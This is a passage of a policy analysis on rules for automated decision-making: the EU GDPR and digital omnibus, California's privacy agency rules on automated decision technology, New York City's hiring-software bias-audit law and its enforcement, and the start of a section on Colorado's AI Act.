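None of these studies tested the Commission's predicted saving of €2.3 billion. The GDPR surely produced some savings, since it abolished the general duty to notify national authorities of data processing. But the evidence suggests that businesses did not save money overall. In the German survey, 85% of developers named administrative burdens as a challenge of compliance, and some mentioned the cost of data protection officers, which the Commission had expected most small firms to avoid. The review also cites research that found workload and compliance costs rose in the smallest member states.

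The British government was therefore probably right that the Commission had underestimated the burden. The government's larger claim, that costs would far outweigh benefits, is untested because nobody has measured the benefits well enough to compare them with the costs.

The GDPR only partly harmonised enforcement. By April 2022, a single text had replaced the national laws, and regulators had issued 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion. But when Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, other national regulators objected, and their joint board forced a reassessment. The final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The one-stop shop produced a single European decision in that case, but companies and complainants had to wait while the regulators argued. In 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation to speed up cross-border cases.

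### The digital omnibus

The Commission now promises savings from loosening the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws, including the EU AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. This total covers several laws and years, so it is not comparable with the €2.3 billion a year promised in 2012.

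The Commission proposed amending the GDPR to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to use such data to train AI. The proposal would also reword Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception for an automated decision even if a person could have made the decision instead.

Member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the narrower definition, which the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They accepted changes on AI training, with safeguards for sensitive data, and would let websites measure their audiences without asking for cookie consent.

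Neither side is satisfied. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was moving in the wrong direction. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners object to what they call a blanket permission for AI training. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

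*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki 2026) states that the Commission did not carry out a comprehensive impact assessment before making this proposal. The new promise will be harder to check than the 2012 forecast, which was too optimistic but set out a baseline and named the source of the savings, so critics had specific claims to dispute.

Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis of the amendments by the Austrian privacy group noyb aimed at identifying the members who want to reduce people's privacy. In early October the political groups still disagreed widely.

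## California's privacy rules on automated decisions, 2021–2026

Like the EU, California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. Voters amended the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 by passing Proposition 24 in 2020. The amended Act directs a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), to write rules on access and opt-out rights "with respect to a business' use of automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". The Act describes profiling but, as LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024) points out, does not define automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The agency therefore had to decide how much a person can rely on software before the decision counts as automated, and most of the dispute was about that.

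### From the clause to the final rules

The agency asked for preliminary comments in 2021 and again in early 2023, before it had a draft to share. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2023) answered the second request on behalf of that consumer organisation. A 2023 draft defined ADMT as roughly any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". The agency had narrowed this wording by the time it formally proposed the rules on November 22, 2024.

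CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records the later steps. The agency held two hearings and extended the comment period to February 19, 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires. In April the board told staff to narrow the text. Members disagreed about the narrowed version (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) but voted 5–0 in May to release it for comment. The board adopted it on July 24 without further substantive changes, and the California Office of Administrative Law approved it in September.

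From January 1, 2027, a business that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a "significant decision" about someone must tell the person beforehand how the technology works and what happens if they opt out. It must let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain afterwards, on request, how it reached the decision. The rules apply to businesses with revenue above about $28 million, and to smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. The same package requires cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. A business must complete a risk assessment before it starts a high-risk activity (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025).

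### A hiring tool and an advertising tool

| | November 2024 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Executes a decision, replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" facilitates it, for example as a "key factor" in a person's decision | Replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement |
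| Uses that trigger the ADMT duties | Significant decisions, some profiling of workers, students and people in public places, behavioural advertising, and some training of ADMT | Significant decisions only |
| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, education, work, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, work and health care |

The final text sets three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

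Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job, and software scores each one from 0 to 100 for a recruiter who decides whom to interview. Under the 2024 proposal, the software was ADMT if the score was a key factor in the recruiter's choice. Under the final text, it is not ADMT if the recruiter understands the score, reads the applications and can overrule the ranking. If the recruiter opens only the top 20, the software has probably rejected the other 480 applicants by itself, and the rules apply.

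Even then, the company may not have to offer an opt-out. In 2024 the agency proposed an exception for hiring software if the company had evaluated it for accuracy and discrimination, written policies for it and trained staff. The final text requires that the software work for the company's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate, but it drops the requirement that the company evaluate the software first. Applicants would still get the notice and the explanation.

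The Act already let Californians stop a business from selling their data or sharing it with other companies for advertising. The 2024 proposal would have added notices and an opt-out for an online shop that chooses advertisements based on what each customer has viewed on its own site. In the final text, the agency stated that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer", so the shop has no ADMT duties. The exclusion appears to cover advertisements of every kind, so software that chooses who sees an advertisement for a job or a loan would also be outside the rules, although it affects who applies.

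### Overbreadth and authority

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre that argued for narrower rules, wrote that even a basic spreadsheet could be ADMT if it "substantially" facilitated a decision. This was correct, because the agency had excluded spreadsheets only if they did not execute, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. An earlier draft gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis used to decide who gets promoted, according to the National Law Review. Under the final text, a spreadsheet can still be ADMT, but only if nobody exercises real judgment over the result.

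ICLE was less accurate when it wrote that the proposal failed to distinguish consequential decisions from routine uses. Most of the duties depended on a list of significant decisions, and the definition covered only technology that processes personal information. The complaint was much more accurate about the advertising and profiling provisions, which the agency removed from the ADMT rules.

Business groups also argued that the agency had no power to regulate decisions made by people. One letter in the CPPA's comment file gave the example of a business that consults a review website's algorithm before hiring a plumber. The proposal covered work for independent contractors, so a large enough business might well have had to notify the plumber. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority and that the draft conflicted with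 existing rights and exemptions.

The agency answered that the clause is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, and that the agency's broad and narrow definitions were both lawful. The text gives the agency some support, since the clause voters approved refers to a business's "use" of a technology that it leaves undefined. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025), from a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, argued that the clause concerns only access and opt-out rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) similarly denied that the agency could require notices before use.

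The California Office of Administrative Law presumably considered these objections, because it examines an agency's claim of authority when a comment challenges it. Its approval is some evidence for the agency's reading of its authority, though a court could disagree. The Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California privacy agency over AI, data rules* reports that several speakers at the hearings predicted a lawsuit if the agency adopted the 2024 text. The agency never adopted that text, so the prediction was not tested.

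### What the agency accepted and rejected

The agency rarely admitted that an objection was correct. For example, it dropped its definition of artificial intelligence but denied that the draft had been confusing or too broad. It said it had used its discretion to "simplify implementation at this time", a phrase it repeated for many of the cuts. It gave more specific reasons for changing the ADMT definition, saying that commenters had asked it to move closer to other jurisdictions and that it wanted to concentrate on the riskier case of decisions without human involvement. It kept the option of revisiting the definition later.

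CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* answers the comments on the revised text. Several firms asked the agency to require review of "necessary" rather than "relevant" information, arguing that a reviewer could never consider everything relevant. The agency refused, replying that nobody has to review "all" information. It accepted a request to clarify that profiling counts as ADMT only when it replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. Federal agencies likewise grant requests to clarify wording more readily than requests to change the substance.

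The rules are still somewhat vague. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* asks how "replace" differs from "substantially replace", and whether software can replace a human decision that no human ever made. The agency's statement of reasons largely answers the second question. The agency deleted "execute a decision" because it thought "replace human decisionmaking" already covered that, so the rules probably include processes that were automated from the start. The difference between "replace" and "substantially replace" is still unclear, but it may not matter much because the rules treat both the same way.

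The Business Software Alliance welcomed the narrower definition but objected to treating the allocation of work as a significant decision. It wrote that software that routes calls in a call centre should not face the same requirements as software that rejects job applicants. The agency kept work allocation as a category but limited it to employees. Employers can refuse opt-outs on roughly the same terms as for hiring, so their remaining burden is mostly providing notices and explanations.

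The Alliance also warned that the agency, the legislature and the state's Civil Rights Council might impose three different sets of rules on employers. The agency responded by borrowing some of the Council's wording and citing consistency with European and Colorado law. The shared wording makes the definitions more alike, but the duties remain separate, so an employer may still have to satisfy more than one regulator. MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* reports that the board also wanted to match Colorado's AI law, which Colorado has since replaced. The Alliance's warning is therefore partly right.

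### Gaps and loopholes

In January 2025, a coalition of labour and privacy groups argued that existing law left a gap for workers, citing legal scholars who find that US law protects them poorly from data-driven management. Its letter described warehouse software that pushes the pace of work to dangerous levels, scheduling software that ignores workers' other commitments, and apps that set gig workers' pay. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), writing for Consumer Reports, also stressed high-stakes decisions that people make with automated help. The file containing the coalition's letter also includes a comment from Velagapudi (2024), a small-business owner who opposed the rules.

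These are real problems, but notices and opt-outs would solve only some of them. A warehouse worker who learns how a quota system works still has to meet the quota. The rules would help more with the coalition's example of biased hiring software, because an explanation could show a rejected applicant that they have grounds for a complaint.

These groups objected to the narrowed text. *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking*, published by the privacy organisation EPIC, said its signers were "deeply disappointed at the substantial weakening". Several commenters predicted that companies would avoid the rules by giving a person a minimal role, as they said employers had done under New York City's hiring-software law. They added that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, so a reviewer may change little. Others proposed requiring that reviewers have enough time and resources.

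The agency replied that a company cannot "self-certify" its way out, and that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time. It did not add this to the rule. The reply may help an investigator argue that a hurried reviewer does not count, but an explicit requirement would be easier to enforce.

The loophole's importance depends on how much it costs to use. At five minutes each, 10,000 applications take more than 800 hours to review, so genuine human involvement can cost more than providing notices and explanations. Having a clerk approve every score would cost less but would not meet the conditions. Companies therefore have an incentive to claim a genuine review while carrying out a superficial one, which outsiders would struggle to detect. This makes the loophole argument plausible, but no company has yet had to comply with the rule or avoid it.

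One commenter also feared that companies would call their software AI and claim exemption, since the agency had deleted the term "AI." The fear is unfounded because the definition covers any technology that meets its criteria, including AI.

The agency cited the GDPR to defend the narrow definition, and critics cited it to ask for a broader one. The word "solely" in Article 22 supports the agency, but the EU court's ruling on credit scores is closer to California's 2024 wording.

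### The legislators' letter

On the last day for comments on the 2024 proposal, 14 Assembly members and four senators sent the agency a letter (Irwin and Alvarez, 2025). They warned of a possible $2 billion state deficit and asked the agency to "redraft all of your regulations to minimize its costs". They also objected to what they called the board's "incorrect interpretation that CPPA is somehow authorized to regulate AI" (see also *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority*, National Law Review, 2025).

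The California Chamber of Commerce drafted the legislators' letter, as its lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. In June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate organisation, cited the letter in its own comment as a reason to stop work on the ADMT rules. A reader of the docket might therefore mistake the California Chamber, the legislators and the U.S. Chamber for three independent voices.

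Eighteen elected officials publicly endorsed the argument by signing the letter, and an agency has good reason to care about that. But the letter is not independent evidence about the law or the cost. Legislators have no special knowledge of what the clause means, since voters approved it through a ballot measure.

Other letters in the file also had hidden or shared drafters. The owners of a construction firm and a weed-control firm both wrote that compliance would take "resources that I would rather reinvest into my company and employees". Velagapudi's cover letter still has template brackets around the company's name and the date. Labour and consumer groups also organised joint letters, but signed them openly as a coalition. Extra copies of a letter add little evidence, as with the mass campaigns in federal dockets.

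It is unclear how much the legislators' letter changed the rules. The board ordered the cuts about six weeks later, and member Drew Liebert told those who had written in that the agency was "listening". TechEquity (2025) and its allies blamed escalating business pressure for the cuts. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency, on April 23, to welcome a decision the board had already made.

### The cost estimates

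The agency's estimates cover the whole package, and cybersecurity audits account for most of the cost.

| | 2024 proposal | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost, all rules | $3.5 billion | about $1.2 billion |
| First-year cost, ADMT rules | $0.8 billion | $143 million |
| Ten-year cost, all rules | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Ten-year benefits, all rules | $186 billion | $282 billion |

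Most of the savings on the ADMT rules come from the narrower definition. The agency now expects 5,233 businesses to have ADMT duties, 10% of the 52,326 that the privacy law covers. That implies a first-year cost of about $27,000 per business. The agency based the 10% on its own "knowledge and expertise", not on a survey.

Part of the fall in the estimated total came from changes in assumptions and timing rather than from lighter duties. The agency decided that all businesses should already be using a security framework, which cut its estimate of audit hours. It also phased in the audits until 2030, which moved costs out of the first year. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists a "less stringent" alternative that costs $7.8 billion, more than the rules the agency adopted. Presumably the agency calculated that figure for comparison with the earlier draft and never updated it.

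The most detailed criticism came from *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), a memo the California Chamber commissioned on the agency's economic study. Genest and Williams argued that the study left out tens of thousands of out-of-state companies, which could add several billion dollars to its cost estimate, and that realistic pay rates would add more than $1 billion. For ADMT, the study counted the cost of programming notices and opt-outs but not the cost of running a human process for people who opt out. This omission was serious for the 2024 proposal but matters less now because the final text has fewer duties and exceptions that are easier to meet.

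Their estimate of lost innovation is much weaker. They took a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global GDP by 7%, applied it to California, and concluded that discouraging even a small fraction of ADMT use could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. They offered no evidence that the rules would discourage that much use. The U.S. Chamber similarly objected to the $143 million figure by citing $335 billion of private investment in AI, which is of little use in estimating what a notice costs.

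Genest and Williams's criticism of the estimated benefits, nearly all of which come from less cybercrime, was better supported. Their figures imply that losses from business email fraud grew about 4.6 times between 2016 and 2023. The agency divided the total percentage increase by eight to get 44.77% a year, then compounded that rate into the future. At that rate, losses would have grown thirteenfold over the original seven years. The correct rate is 24.29%. With this and similar corrections, projected business losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

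The agency seems to have kept the mistake. It raised its forecast of benefits in the tenth year from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, even though it had delayed the audits. The tenth year is now 2037 instead of 2036, and the 67% increase is close to one more year of growth at 66%, the rate the agency had used for data breaches. The corrected rate is about 30%.

The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the study's method but questioned other results, including a projected 36% rise in investment across the state by 2036. None of the $282 billion comes from the ADMT rules, so supporters cannot use the figure to defend them. The agency has no dollar estimate of those rules' benefits.

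Some opponents also handled the numbers badly. Velagapudi's letter put the agency's forecast at $31 billion in direct costs, about three times the agency's actual ten-year total, and a "net loss" of 98,000 jobs. The agency forecast that job loss for the first year and expected a gain of more than 230,000 jobs by the tenth.

### What can be judged before the duties begin

The main objection, that the rules were too broad, was accurate about the 2024 text, which covered ordinary tools and first-party advertising. But the predicted harms, such as less advertising income for online publishers, were never tested because the agency changed the text before it took effect. Any benefits that advocates expected from the broader rules were also never tested.

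Forecasts about the final text also remain untested. Until 2027, nobody can measure how much businesses spend on notices, how many people opt out, or whether any company leaves California or abandons a product because of the ADMT rules. Velagapudi wrote of having already left the state because of its regulations, but that was in 2024, so these rules cannot have been the cause.

The first useful numbers should arrive in April 2028, when businesses must report how many risk assessments they have done for each type of activity, including the use of ADMT for significant decisions. If far fewer than 5,233 businesses report any for ADMT, the agency may have overestimated how many use it, or companies may have added a human reviewer to avoid the rules. The totals won't be enough to tell which happened. The agency can demand the full assessments from businesses that report using ADMT, but companies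 that claim human involvement may have none to hand over, so testing the loophole argument will probably require investigations.

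## New York City's audit law for hiring software, 2021–2025

Several commenters in California predicted that companies would give a person a token role in automated decisions, as they said employers had done in New York City. New York City is the best place to test that prediction because its law on hiring software has applied since July 2023, and academic researchers and state auditors have checked what employers did.

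Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless some other law, such as disability law, requires it.

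The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Rejected applicants cannot sue under it. The law places its duties on employers, although most rent the software from vendors, because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

### How the audit measures bias

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. Suppose a bank uses software to choose which applicants for teller jobs to interview. The figures below are invented.

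| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 300 | 102 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black | 250 | 75 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Race unknown | 100 | not used | not used | not used |

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 30% of Black applicants are selected and the highest group's rate is 40%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The auditor does the same for men and women and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

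A ratio of 0.75 fails the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish the 0.75 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 45% of women and 55% of men do, the ratio of women's share to men's is 0.82. An employer that interviews only the top tenth might be excluding far more women than that ratio suggests.

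### Two drafts and two hearings

DCWP had to write rules explaining the law. It proposed a first draft on September 23, 2022 (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, 2023), and held a hearing that November. It published a second draft in December and held another hearing in January 2023. After postponing enforcement twice, it issued the final rule on April 6 and began enforcing it on July 5 (Epstein Becker & Green, *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, 2023).

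Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 comments from the last round, some of which they had written. They counted 13 from civil society organisations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from hiring platforms. Labour unions sent few, although the law was about workers.

Vendors and platforms generally called the law too broad and too burdensome. The most concrete argument about the burden in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's file on the second draft, came from the hospital system NYU Langone Health. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and warned that the ten-day notice would prolong staff shortages and harm patients. But the rules let an employer put the notice in the job advertisement, so the ten days could run while applications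 were still coming in, which made the argument weaker than it sounds.

A commenter who signed as Chris worried about the auditors, pointing out that AI auditing was itself becoming an industry with economic interests and that employers would have to buy audits in an unregulated market. The audit firm Holistic AI and the vendor retrain.ai both raised problems with small samples. A commenter named Tim argued that recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds are more biased than software and leave no record to audit, so the city risked protecting the worse method.

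Civil society groups disagreed about whether to revise the law or scrap it. One local coalition opposed it because it ignored software that assigns work or disciplines staff. The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and despite their disagreement, the groups often predicted that "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the phrase.

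DCWP kept the phrase. The council had written it into the law, so the agency probably could not have deleted it, but it could have interpreted it broadly. Instead it decided that the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The agency also changed other wording between the drafts and the final rule, and those changes did not all favour the same side.

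| Subject | Earlier draft | Final rule | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that conflicts with other evidence | Counts if the employer uses it to "overrule or modify" other conclusions | Counts only if the employer uses it to "overrule" them | Employers and vendors |
| Type of software | Counts only if developers refined it with cross-validation or separate training and test data | Condition removed, so more software counts | Advocates |
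| Independent auditor | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Also rules out anyone with a job at, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor | Advocates and audit firms |
| Measure for scoring tools | Each group's average score | Share of each group scoring above the median | Neither side clearly |
| Small groups | A ratio for every group | Auditor may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data | Vendors and auditors |

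The change from averages to medians corrected a flaw. If a tool gave every man 90 points and every woman 80, the ratio of the averages would be 0.89, close to parity, even though every man scored higher than every woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the ratio under the median measure would be zero. Holistic AI warned that scores bunched at two extremes could make the new measure misleading too.

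The most important test for scope was how much weight the employer gave the software's score. Suppose the score and a recruiter's rating each count for 40% of a decision and references count for 20%. The score does not outweigh every other criterion, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule the recruiter. If the score counts for 41% and the rating for 39%, the law applies. Few recruiters use explicit percentages, so in practice the employer decides whether the score outweighs the other criteria. Groves and colleagues add that the final definition excludes software whose weights a person set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory.

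### What researchers and state auditors found

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked whether employers were posting audits and notices. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

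Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used software the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to post one. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants directly. The sample also leans toward professional jobs.

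For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had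 supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells bias audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about whether the companies' auditors were independent. DCWP had taken the companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it had not checked any that had published nothing.

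In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But it had received very few complaints, and applicants who never get a notice seldom know they have anything to complain about. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for violations no one had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

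### Why so few employers published audits

Critics of the definition say that employers used it to exempt themselves. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is consistent with the critics' claim but doesn't prove it, because employers with no hiring software would give the same answer. Groves and colleagues' interviews with auditors give stronger evidence. One auditor said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and others said clients had asked whether an audit was worth the money. Some employers also told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

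Weak enforcement is another explanation. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. Wright and colleagues thought the law didn't let DCWP investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that it did. The auditors are probably right, since DCWP had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

Lawyers may also have advised employers not to publish their audits. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several audit firms said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the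 software.

The published results at first seemed to support this explanation. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. But in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an audit with one low ratio among twenty counts towards the 53%. Still, many organisations published unflattering results, so fear of lawsuits cannot have stopped everyone from publishing.

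The data only partly distinguish between these explanations. The best evidence is that Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. Organisations that published in 2023 had mostly accepted that the law covered their software, so the narrow definition alone doesn't easily explain why about half had no visible audit a year later. Some may have stopped using the software or given it less weight, and the researchers may have missed a few reports. But we would also expect this drop if employers had noticed that nobody was checking. The 17 potential violations, too, came from companies that had published audits, which suggests that stricter enforcement would have improved compliance even under the existing definition.

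The data do not show how much each cause mattered for the much larger number of employers that never published anything. The evidence therefore partly supports the loophole prediction. Avoiding the law was easy, very few employers published audits, and auditors describe clients using the definition to avoid coverage, but nobody has counted how many employers did so.

### Vagueness, cost and missing data

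The vagueness argument was accurate. In 2026 DLA Piper was still telling employers that whether the law covers a tool is "highly fact-specific". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers complained about the vagueness in their comments but mostly benefited from it afterwards, because they settled the unclear points themselves and DCWP rarely questioned their decisions.

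The warnings about auditors also proved accurate. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in the audits and found no agreement on who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit. Other auditors sold advice to the firms they audited, a practice that US law strictly limits for financial auditors.

Missing data was an even larger problem than the comments about sample size suggested. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they analyzed. In the invented bank example, suppose all 100 applicants of unknown race were Black. If the software rejected them all, the true ratio for Black applicants would be 0.54 instead of 0.75. If it advanced them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, 50%, and a ratio of 1.00.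 Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some auditors guessed applicants' missing race or sex data from their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

The cost warnings remain mostly untested. Few employers seem to have paid for an audit, and nobody has measured how much they spent or whether notices delayed hiring at hospitals. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had dropped them for New York jobs to comply, as a commenter named Tim had feared employers would. Whether this left applicants worse off depends on how biased the human reviewers were, which no law requires employers to measure.

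### Supporters' hopes for transparency

The law's supporters hoped that publishing audit results would help applicants choose where to apply and push employers toward fairer software. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often failed to find a notice or audit within 30 minutes, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Only 31% of the documents they thought were audit reports actually were. None of the reports explained its numbers well enough to guide an applicant, and an applicant who did understand them had no general right to a human reviewer.

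The audits often revealed little about a particular employer. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. In 16% of reports, the auditor used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they would show almost no bias whatever the software did.

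A few auditors said that the law had prompted clients to document their systems and discuss responsible use, and one described it as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. Nobody has shown that discrimination in hiring fell, and researchers have no good way to find out because there is no central archive of audits or count of the tools in use.

### Changes in 2026

The law's main duties were the same in August 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such software affects the city's own employees and uses the 2021 definition unchanged. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but not bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, which New York's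 audit law does not do.

Enforcement in New York may become stricter. Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

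DCWP could settle much of the argument about the definition by asking a random sample of large employers which hiring software they use and how much weight they give its output. Under its previous leadership, the department refused to look for violations that no one had complained about.

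## Colorado's AI Act and its replacement, 2024–2026

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on automated decisions that was much broader than New York City's, which covers only hiring and promotion. Colorado replaced the law in 2026, before anyone had enforced it. The replacement dropped most of the duties that businesses had objected to, and the state then asked for comments on rules to carry it out. Colorado is therefore a good place to check whether narrowing a law ends the objections to it.

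### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

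The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, disability and similar characteristics.

Colorado's original AI Act would have covered, for example, a landlord with 80 employees that rented software to score applicants for flats. The developer would have had to tell the landlord what kind of data it had used to train the software, how it had tested for bias and what the software's limits were. The landlord would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact every year and after any substantial change, and notify applicants before deciding. It would have owed rejected applicants the principal reasons, an explanation of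 how much the score had contributed, a chance to correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, an appeal to a person. If the landlord discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

A business with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions, but it still owed reasonable care and the notices. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

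Legislators tried to preempt the argument that the act was too broad by listing excluded tools, such as calculators, databases and spreadsheets. But the list excluded almost nothing, because the exclusion did not apply if a tool was a substantial factor in a decision, and a tool that was not a substantial factor fell outside the act anyway.

### The signing letter and the delay

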